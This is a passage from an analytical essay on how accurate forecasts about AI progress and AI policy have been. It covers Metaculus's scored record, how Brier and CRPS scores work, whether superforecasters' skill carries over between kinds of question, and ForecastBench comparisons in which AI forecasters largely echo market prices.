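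The experts' forecasts were less settled when they assumed rapid AI progress by 2030. Under that assumption, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least five would be. Experts who gave higher probabilities argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

Security questions can also be trend-like. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median expert forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, which implies annual growth of about 14% and 22%. Even the higher forecast is well below the roughly $87 billion that losses would reach if they kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate. As with spending on AI, participants had past figures to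 work from and expected growth to slow.

### The Metaculus record on AI

The accuracy of LEAP participants' policy forecasts won't be known for years. Metaculus has far more settled questions about AI, and three analyses cover much of its record up to 2023.

Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, looked at 64 resolved questions and used the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious. Metaculus (2023) analysed 152 questions and averaged the score over the whole time each was open. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, studied 69 questions from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned and used the last forecast before each question closed.

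The three sets of questions partly overlap, so they aren't independent evidence. The CRPS in the table is a score for whole probability distributions, and lower is better.

| Format and analysis | Settled questions | Forecasters' result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, 2021 | 41 | Brier score 0.203 | 0.25 for always saying 50% |
| Yes-or-no, Metaculus 2023 | 64 | Brier score 0.207 | 0.25 for always saying 50% |
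| Numeric, 2021 | 16 | 2 results inside the middle half of the forecast | 8 expected |
| Numeric, tournament | 69 | Log score 0.70 (higher is better) | 0 for a flat forecast |
| Numeric and date, Metaculus 2023 | 88 | CRPS 0.096 | 0.172 for a flat forecast |
| Date, 2021 | 7 of 41 | 6 events earlier than forecast | See below |

### Yes-or-no questions

Metaculus published its analysis partly to answer a critic who had found a Brier score of 0.237 on a smaller set of AI questions and called this close to chance. Across all 64 yes-or-no questions, Metaculus found that the community prediction scored 0.207. The "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result further from 50%, scored 0.182.

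Metaculus argued that a score near 0.2 can be respectable if the questions are hard. When an event has a 30% chance, even a forecaster who correctly says 30% gets an average score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Metaculus researchers simulated a perfectly calibrated community, in which, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and found that it would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

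This is a fair reply to the claim that the forecasts were no better than coin flips, but beating coin flips is an easy test. In *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, Vasco Grilo calculates a similar score of 0.210 for the community on AI questions. A forecaster would get that score by giving 54% to the correct outcome on every yes-or-no question.

Base rates are a harder baseline to beat, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) explains. If only 16% of past questions on a subject ended in "yes", a forecaster with no other information can answer 16% every time. On Metaculus's main feed, about 70% of questions end in "no". Only 11 of Dillon's 41 yes-or-no questions ended in "yes", so someone who answered 30% to all of them would have scored 0.197, slightly better than the community's 0.203. The difference is meaningless with so few questions, but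 the community had no visible advantage over this very crude rule.

AI questions also seem to be harder than others. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* gives a score of 0.126 for the whole site up to March 2023, averaged over the life of each question. The score depends on when forecasts are counted. On the same page, a reader who looked only at the forecasts standing when each question was settled found 0.092.

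The evidence on calibration is mixed. Dillon found that the community's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the 41 developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been 2.5%. AI questions are rarely independent, so the evidence of bias is weaker than the 2.5% implies. Yet the community's Brier score was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected from perfectly calibrated forecasts. The Brier score can therefore be close to its expected value even when forecasts lean too high or too low.

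Metaculus grouped its 64 questions by forecast probability and drew a 50% interval around the share in each group that resolved "yes". About half of the intervals included the ideal value, as expected if the forecasts were calibrated. But with 64 questions spread over several groups, this check could miss fairly large errors.

### Numeric questions

Dillon found forecasters badly overconfident when predicting quantities, even though they usually have past values to work from. Only 2 of 16 results fell between the community's 25th and 75th percentiles, where half should have fallen. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasts would do that badly about 0.2% of the time.

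Eight results pointed to faster progress than forecast (or a less safe outcome), and eight pointed to slower progress (or a safer one). The two results inside the range were both counts of research papers, which Dillon thought were easier to extrapolate. Other questions depended on things outside AI. For example, demand from bitcoin miners raised the price of graphics chips and made one forecast very inaccurate.

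In Prieto's tournament, about 70% of the final forecasts beat a flat forecast, which treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average log score was 0.70, worse than the 2.17 for all numeric and date questions on Metaculus, even though the tournament offered prize money. The questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have put less work into them. Prieto found no sign that forecasts were worse on questions with longer horizons.

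Forecasters in the tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts showed no overall bias.

Prieto warns against reading too much into this pattern. The computing questions included one on the total processing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, many of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

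The community's forecasts look better on numeric and date questions combined, with a CRPS of 0.096 compared with 0.172 for a flat forecast. The Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the community, at 0.103, although it had done better on yes-or-no questions. One of the researchers explained in the comments that the community had been overconfident on its worst AI questions, so making its forecasts more extreme added to the error. This fits what Dillon found two years earlier.

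Another reader pointed out that Metaculus was grading its own forecasts. The researcher who wrote the code offered to share it but had not published it with the analysis.

### Date questions

Seven of the 41 date questions in Dillon's analysis had been settled. Six of those seven events came earlier than the community's median forecast, and five of the six came before its 25th percentile. At first, these results look like strong evidence that AI progress was faster than forecast.

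But most of the 41 questions were about distant events, so the settled ones are mainly those whose events happened early. To avoid this problem, Dillon checked how many of the 41 events the community had expected to happen by then.

| Community's chance that the event would have happened | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

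The community's forecasts implied that about six or more of the 11 events given at least a 25% chance would happen, even if every probability was at the bottom of its band. Only four did. This is weak evidence in the other direction, that events come later than forecast. Dillon notes that perhaps one more event should have been counted as happening, which would almost close the gap.

These questions date from before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the community's dates for AGI are too early or too late today.

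### Why the scores aren't comparable

Metaculus concluded that its users had done considerably better on numeric and date questions than on yes-or-no ones. To see why this is doubtful, it helps to know how the CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) works. Imagine turning a question about a quantity into many yes-or-no questions: will the result be at most 1, at most 2, and so on up to the top of the allowed range? The CRPS is the average Brier score over all of these thresholds:

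CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx

Here x is a position in the question's range, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the result is at or below x. The last term is 1 if the result is at or below x and 0 otherwise.

Many thresholds are far from any plausible result, so they are easy to forecast and lower the average error. A flat forecast scores 0.172 on Metaculus's questions with thresholds, whereas always saying 50% scores 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. Compared with these baselines, the community's error was 17% lower on yes-or-no questions and 44% lower on the others.

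But the second figure depends on the range that the question's author chose. Suppose a forecaster thinks a result is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60, and it turns out to be 55. If the question allows answers from 0 to 100, the forecaster scores 0.029, which is 66% lower than a flat forecast's score. If it allows answers from 0 to 200, the same forecast scores 0.015, which is 89% lower. The percentage rises because the flat forecast now covers more implausible answers, even though the forecaster knows no more than before.

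Brier scores have a similar problem because they depend on where the questions' boundaries fall. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used 464 Metaculus questions, some of which divided an economic statistic into ranges. For example, three yes-or-no questions might cover inflation below 2%, between 2% and 3%, and above 3%. Suppose a forecaster expects 2.6%, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If that distribution is right, the expected Brier score averaged over the three questions is about 0.016. With boundaries at 2.5% and 2.7% instead, it is about 0.221. Lu therefore warns that Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

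Like the rephrased FrontierMath question, these inflation questions have yes-or-no answers but aren't event-like, because a forecaster would still start from the monthly series. Most of Dillon's yes-or-no questions were about whether some AI development, often a benchmark result, would happen by a given date. So the Metaculus scores for yes-or-no questions mostly measure accuracy in forecasting AI progress, and can't be used to judge accuracy on laws, bans or other political decisions.

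### Settled questions about policy and companies

Metaculus's 2023 analysis included questions about AI laws, export bans and company strategy, but gave no separate score for them. Its more recent tournaments have the same drawback. The main scores in Metaculus's analysis of a January to April 2026 tournament combine AI questions with questions on elections, petrol prices and the weather.

One question in that tournament was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on May 1, 2026, and the answer was yes. The accuracy record lacks event-like questions such as this one, for which few people would have had a useful base rate, because it was about the US government giving that label to a leading American AI company. Metaculus gives the outcome as an example but not the probabilities that forecasters had assigned to it. The question was about Anthropic's status on a single day,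 so if the government had made the designation in March and dropped it in April, the answer would have been no.

Metaculus also annulled 30 of the tournament's 327 questions, about 9%. Annulling questions with no clear answer is sensible, but it may remove more event-like questions than trend-like ones, because an official statistic usually gives a clear result, while people can argue about whether a directive amounts to a restriction.

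Some public policy forecasts reveal little about forecasters' skill. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a crowd's forecast on whether the US would introduce new or expanded export controls on advanced AI chips, cloud computing or model weights in 2025. Two weeks before the end of the year, the consensus was 9%, based on 23 forecasts. If the answer was no, that forecast would get an excellent Brier score of 0.008, but most of the uncertainty had gone by then. Scores for policy questions are much more informative when they use forecasts made months ahead.

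AI Digest's survey for 2025 collected early forecasts of only three company decisions, all about OpenAI's danger ratings. The median forecasts on these did slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI well have done worse on politics. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's development. Nardo finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, including those about chatbots turning into agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but that its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Nardo's explanation is that people could forecast capabilities by taking steady trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction, but that this method often fails or gives the wrong answer for politics.

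That is plausible, and it fits the distinction between trend-like and event-like questions. But Kokotajlo's story is one person's work, and people remember it because so much of the technical part came true. It also gives a sequence of events instead of probabilities, so a reader has to decide afterwards how close each prediction came.

A proper test would need far more settled questions than anyone has scored. Suppose one forecaster gives each AI policy decision a 50% chance and another gives each 30%. By the log-score method used earlier for rare events, it would take about 35 independent questions to favour one forecaster by 20 to 1. Policy decisions are rarely independent, because the same few officials make many of them and a change of government can affect them all. With the average correlation of 0.1 used earlier, even an unlimited number of questions would provide no more evidence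 than 10 independent ones, so telling which forecaster is better would require questions from several governments or countries.

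## Whether skill carries over between kinds of question

Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions about politics and economics. Anyone who relies on them to forecast an AI ban or an AI catastrophe assumes that their skill carries over. The most modest claim is *persistence*, meaning that people who forecast well one year will do so again the next year on similar questions, and the evidence for it is good. The evidence is mixed on the bolder claim that they will also do well on other subjects or over much longer periods. There is hardly any evidence on the boldest claim, that people who are more accurate on trend-like questions about AI, such as next year's benchmark scores, are also more accurate on event-like ones, such as whether a government will block a release.

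### Persistence

The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the IARPA tournament. After each year, it put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called superforecasters, in small teams for the next year. If they had just been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average, but Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* that they stayed well ahead of the other participants. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report a correlation of about 0.65 between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from year to year.

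With a correlation of 0.65, someone who scores two standard deviations above average in one year should expect to score about 1.3 above average in the next, because part of a top score is luck.

The project grouped superforecasters into teams when it selected them, so some of their continued success may have come from their new teammates. But organisers can identify good forecasters in advance and benefit from doing so. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compares large, ordinary crowds with small groups of elite forecasters and finds that the small groups were more accurate, both when people traded in a prediction market and when they simply stated probabilities. The two systems worked equally well for identifying skilled forecasters.

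### Forecasters and experts outside AI

Tetlock's first large study of political experts, which looked one to five years ahead, found that specialists struggled to beat outsiders in the specialists' own fields. This is evidence against forecasting skill being tied to a subject. But specialists also had trouble beating simple base rates on changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators, so outsiders did almost as well partly because the specialists had little skill themselves.

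A claim much more favorable to generalists is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts who could read secret information. The columnist David Ignatius published this figure in the *Washington Post* in 2013 after someone leaked it to him. The intelligence agencies never denied it, but much of the underlying information is classified, so outsiders can't check it properly.

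Even if the figure is right, it may be weak evidence about expertise. The analysts forecast on an internal prediction market and chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Access to secret information could also have made the analysts less accurate, since experiments have found that people tend to give it more weight than public information.

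The prediction market may have been a handicap, because security rules limited who could trade, and a market with few traders can produce poor prices. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, markets and polls were about equally accurate overall, so using a market isn't necessarily a disadvantage. But markets in which traders deal directly with each other did worse than those with an automated dealer that always offers a price, especially on questions that attracted little trading. The 30% gap could therefore reflect how each side combined its forecasts as well as who made them.

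In the XPT, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the first questions to come due. This is some evidence that general forecasting skill can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. It doesn't show that the superforecasters who were best on politics were also best on AI. Testing that would require comparing the same people's scores on both.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

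Very few numerical forecasts made decades ahead have been scored. One exception is a small side project of Tetlock's study of political experts, which he and his colleagues scored in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, describes two rounds of questions. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered a similar set of 21 questions and 40 more about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

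These questions are event-like, but easier than most event-like questions about AI. A country's first nuclear test happens only once, but other countries have tested weapons before, and a weapons programme usually leaves signs. The researchers chose things that change slowly so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of predicting them correctly.

People counted as experts if the subject was a large part of their professional work. By that definition, there were 4 experts on nuclear proliferation in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and 9 on borders.

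| | Nuclear status | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in Brier score per extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Forecasts above 50% that were wrong, experts | 23% | 24% |
| Forecasts above 50% that were wrong, others | 45% | 27% |
| Questions where the change happened within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |

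The nuclear experts did better than the other participants, and over 10 and 25 years they easily beat both a no-change forecast and one based on the true frequency of change. The border experts did no better than the other participants. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy fell 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that some long-range events are predictable, and that a short-range advantage can hold at longer ranges where specialists know something useful.

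The nuclear experts were also better at working out how risk accumulates. If an event has a constant probability f in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10% chance every five years implies a chance of about 41% over 25 years. Most participants who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts too little for longer periods, and the nuclear experts came closest to this calculation. This reasoning might well carry over to other subjects, including AI, but it only helps if the starting probability is about right and the risk stays roughly constant.

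The nuclear result is based on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the total of five comes from counting Pakistan and North Korea in both rounds. The statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, round and period as separate, but they overlap heavily. For example, Pakistan's 1998 tests settled its 5-, 10- and 25-year questions from 1997, so someone who was right about Pakistan would have looked skilled over all three periods.

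Participants also had little time, about a minute per country, and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. And the study compares experts with non-experts, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who did best over 5 years also did best over 25.

The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a question much closer to those about AI catastrophe. The nuclear experts put the chance at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the others would have scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.73 against the experts' 0.85. The ranking of the two groups therefore depended on a single outcome, which could perhaps have gone the other way.

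The two groups hardly differed over longer periods. Experts gave a 40% chance of nuclear use within 100 years, and the others gave 42%. So even someone sure that the nuclear experts' skill would hold over a century would barely change their estimate of the risk by choosing the experts' forecast over the others'.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs in the XPT

The XPT's organisers hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. After the first 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

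A lack of correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about 2100 doesn't show that skill fails to carry over to long-run questions, because no one knows yet whose beliefs are accurate. Suppose the true risk is 3% and skill carries over perfectly. The best short-run forecasters would all give answers near 3%. The worst might be split evenly between 0.5% and 5.5%, which also average 3%. Short-run accuracy would then be uncorrelated with how high people's long-run forecasts were, even though the best forecasters were much closer to the truth.

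A strong correlation wouldn't have proved that skill carries over, either. Someone who expects rapid AI progress will forecast benchmark results well in years when progress is rapid, and may give a high chance of catastrophe for the same reason. That expectation could be right about benchmarks but still lead to a wrong forecast about catastrophe.

Pooling questions on different subjects could also have hidden a pattern. Participants who expected fast technological progress would have tended to do well on AI and badly on hydrogen and carbon capture. If they were also more worried about AI, their good and bad results would have partly cancelled out in the overall accuracy score.

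The XPT result neither supports nor refutes the idea that skill carries over between kinds of question, so nobody can yet use short-run scores to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and the experts' 3%.

### How noise hides a real correlation

Even a study that scored the same people on both kinds of question could miss a real connection between their skill at each, because a person's average score is part skill and part luck. The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of the variation between people that comes from skill. Researchers can estimate it by splitting the questions at random into two halves and checking how closely people's scores on the halves match.

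If luck on one set of questions is unrelated to luck on the other, it spreads the scores out without making them move together. The correlation that researchers observe is then smaller than the true correlation between the skills:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of first set × reliability of second set)

Suppose the true correlation between skill on trend-like and event-like questions is 0.6. Suppose also that the trend-like scores have a reliability of 0.6, but the event-like scores have a reliability of only 0.2, because there were few event-like questions and most of the events never happened. The observed correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.21. In a study of 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so researchers would probably report finding no connection. They would need about 180 people for an 80% chance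 of detecting the correlation.

The same problem affects the XPT's near-zero correlations between accuracy and beliefs, but luck in how questions turn out affects only the accuracy scores. If those scores had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 with beliefs would appear as 0.28, which would have been statistically significant with 169 participants. If the reliability were only 0.1, which is possible with 38 questions whose outcomes were related, the same correlation would appear as 0.13 and could easily have gone undetected.

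Luck can also make a correlation look too strong. The formula assumes that luck on the two sets is unrelated, but an AI breakthrough could raise benchmark scores and lead to new laws in the same year. People who expected rapid progress would then do well on both kinds of question. Splitting the questions into halves wouldn't reveal this, because the same breakthrough would affect both halves.

### ForecastBench as a partial test

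ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters, scores the same forecasters on two types of yes-or-no question. *Dataset questions* come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics or the monthly number of protests in a country. *Market questions*, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites including Polymarket and Metaculus.

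Dataset questions are mostly trend-like, but market questions include both kinds. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that one market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can answer largely from temperature data. Few dataset or market questions are about AI. A match between the two rankings would therefore be only indirect evidence that skill on AI benchmarks carries over to AI policy.

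The human forecasts come from July 2024. For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public and gave each person 20 questions from a set of 200. The table gives Brier scores for each human group's median forecast and for some AI models of the time.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 |
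| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown prices | 0.138 | 0.133 |
| GPT-4, shown market prices | 0.167 | 0.096 |

The superforecasters came first on both types of question, but the order below them changed. Claude beat the public on dataset questions but did worse on market questions. GPT-4 did worse than Claude on dataset questions but better on market questions when both models were given the market prices.

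Among the eight AI entries in the overall top ten, the rankings on trend-like and event-like questions were nearly opposite (rank correlation about −0.7). Selection partly explains this, because an entry that did badly on both types would not have reached the top ten, and those that did tended to make up for a weakness on one type with a strength on the other. Several entries were also the same model with different instructions. A meaningful correlation would have to include the weak entries.

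Another flaw in the market scores from 2024 is that they partly measure agreement with other people. Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on still-open questions by how close they were to the crowd's latest forecast.

The 2024 data are of little help in comparing individual superforecasters. About eight superforecasters answered each question, so each person answered roughly 41. By August 2026, 57 of the 200 questions were market questions with known answers. A typical superforecaster had answered about a dozen of these, and scores on so few questions are mostly luck. The superforecasters also saw each other's forecasts halfway through the exercise, which would have made their final answers more alike.

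AI systems have answered far more questions. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that OpenAI's o3 was the best AI model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions. Superforecasters were still ahead of both. But GPT-4.5 came top without showing much skill of its own at forecasting events, because it had seen the market prices and mostly repeated them. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions.

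### The claim that AI has caught up

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. An AI system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions for the first time. AI systems had matched them on dataset questions in May.

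The institute considers the market result important because these questions often require judgement about one-off events. But it says the results fit parity between Cassi's system and the superforecasters better than an AI lead. The p-value for a difference between the two was 0.41, so the data gave no good reason to think either was better.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human forecasts were two years old. AI systems keep improving and answer new questions, while the superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024. The institute adjusts for question difficulty to compare the two, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters had worked largely alone. That is somewhat unfair, because they could discuss the questions for about half of the nine days. However, they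 could not update their forecasts later.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that AI developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can train their systems for them. The superforecasters in 2024 had no such preparation. If developers have trained their systems for these questions, a high score on them may be weak evidence of how a system would handle anything else.

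The objection that human forecasts are out of date has weakened since July. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports on a Metaculus contest in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answered the same new questions. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a negligible margin (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, but as a team the AI systems had caught up. The published totals don't separate trend-like from event-like questions, so they can't show whether the AI systems were equally good at both.

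Copying is a more serious problem when using ForecastBench to study transfer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did reliably better after correction for multiple tests. The comparison is a little harsh on the forecasters, because the price in their instructions was ten days older than the one used for scoring. But 75% of the entries on the leaderboard would have done as well or better by submitting that older price unchanged.

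Dominus also looked at models that answered the same market questions with and without the price. ForecastBench now reports scores on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Answering 50% every time scores 50, and a perfect record scores 100. The models typically scored 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 when they saw it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9. Most of the models' apparent skill at forecasting events therefore came from the people who set the price.

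Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each has a low p-value when tested alone (0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters), and Dominus argues that this is a fair test because others had already singled them out. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasons. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) similarly finds that general-purpose models add little to the market price, and that the superforecasters added much more. That preprint appeared in June, before Cassi's result, so it doesn't rule out a specialised system doing better.

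### Why AI systems may differ from people

A correlation across AI systems could easily be higher than one across people, because the systems vary so much in general ability. A new, large model will be much better than an old, small one at nearly everything. Karger and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68 between models' scores on a popular test of chatbot quality and their Brier scores, so models that people preferred as chatbots also tended to forecast better. Superforecasters have all passed the same demanding selection, and comparing people who are all very good makes any correlation between their skills look smaller.

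Newer models do better on both types of question. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores were falling by 0.020 a year on dataset questions, and by 0.036 on market questions when models had no access to prices. This suggests that some general ability helps with both. But improvement across successive generations of models doesn't show which of two equally advanced systems would be better at event-like questions.

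Developers can also give an AI system a narrower skill than a person would usually have, by training it on thousands of past questions of one type or building it to look up a data series and calculate how often the series has risen. Someone who learned to forecast share prices, riots and inflation would probably pick up habits that helped with elections, but an AI system might learn only the format of the questions.

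In ForecastBench's first round, models did much worse on questions about two events together, such as the chance that both would happen, than on questions about each event separately. The best model's Brier score on the full set of questions, including these combinations, was 0.130. The superforecasters would have scored 0.076 even if they had treated the two events as unrelated. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a similar weakness with conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

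Questions about AI itself may be another exception. Alexander argues that methods that work in other fields seem to fail here, because both top human forecasters and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. If he is right, general forecasting skill doesn't fully carry over even to trend-like questions about AI. But some experts he mentions don't think there is a problem. As with the XPT's benchmark results, the underestimates might all reflect a single surprise that lasted several years.

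AI systems have a big advantage as research subjects because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Dominus cites an analysis by the institute in which rankings on market questions became fairly stable after 50 days, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. If both types of question had a reliability of 0.85, noise would lower a true correlation of 0.6 only to 0.51. Researchers could therefore learn a lot about transfer in AI systems, provided they kept the systems from seeing market prices and didn't assume that people work the same way.

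### A study that could settle the question for people

To find out whether skill at trend-like AI questions carries over to event-like ones, researchers would need to score the same forecasters on both. The forecasters would work alone and answer months ahead, without seeing market prices or each other's answers. Researchers would sort the questions into the two kinds before anyone answered them, and would give both kinds the same range of due dates, which the XPT did not do.

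Event-like questions would be the bottleneck. Suppose that only 2% of the variation in people's scores on a single event-like question reflects skill. The reliability of a set of n such questions is:

reliability = 0.02n / (1 + 0.02(n − 1))

The reliability of the event-like scores is about 0.29 with 20 questions and about 0.55 with 60. In a study with 300 people, a reliability of 0.8 for the trend-like scores, and a true correlation of 0.5, 20 event-like questions would give a 95% interval for the true correlation of roughly 0.27 to 0.72, which is too wide to tell whether the connection is weak or strong. With 60, the interval would be about 0.34 to 0.65. The real intervals would be wider, because the researchers wouldn't know the reliabilities exactly.

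The study would need fairly independent outcomes, such as decisions by several governments, courts and companies, as well as accidents and other events that don't depend on any of them. It would also have to run for several years, preferably including one of disappointing AI progress. If people who expected rapid progress did well on both kinds of question only in years when progress was rapid, their success would be due to that expectation rather than general skill.

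LEAP could become such a study, since at its present pace it will put about 200 questions to the same people in three years. But many of its event-like questions are about 2030 or later, so it would need many more that can be settled within a year or two. These would be about smaller events, such as whether a regulator will fine an AI company or a court will block a product. Even then, the results would show only whether skill carries over to events of that size. Applying them to a catastrophe would mean also assuming that the people who foresee fines and court orders are better at foreseeing something that has never happened.
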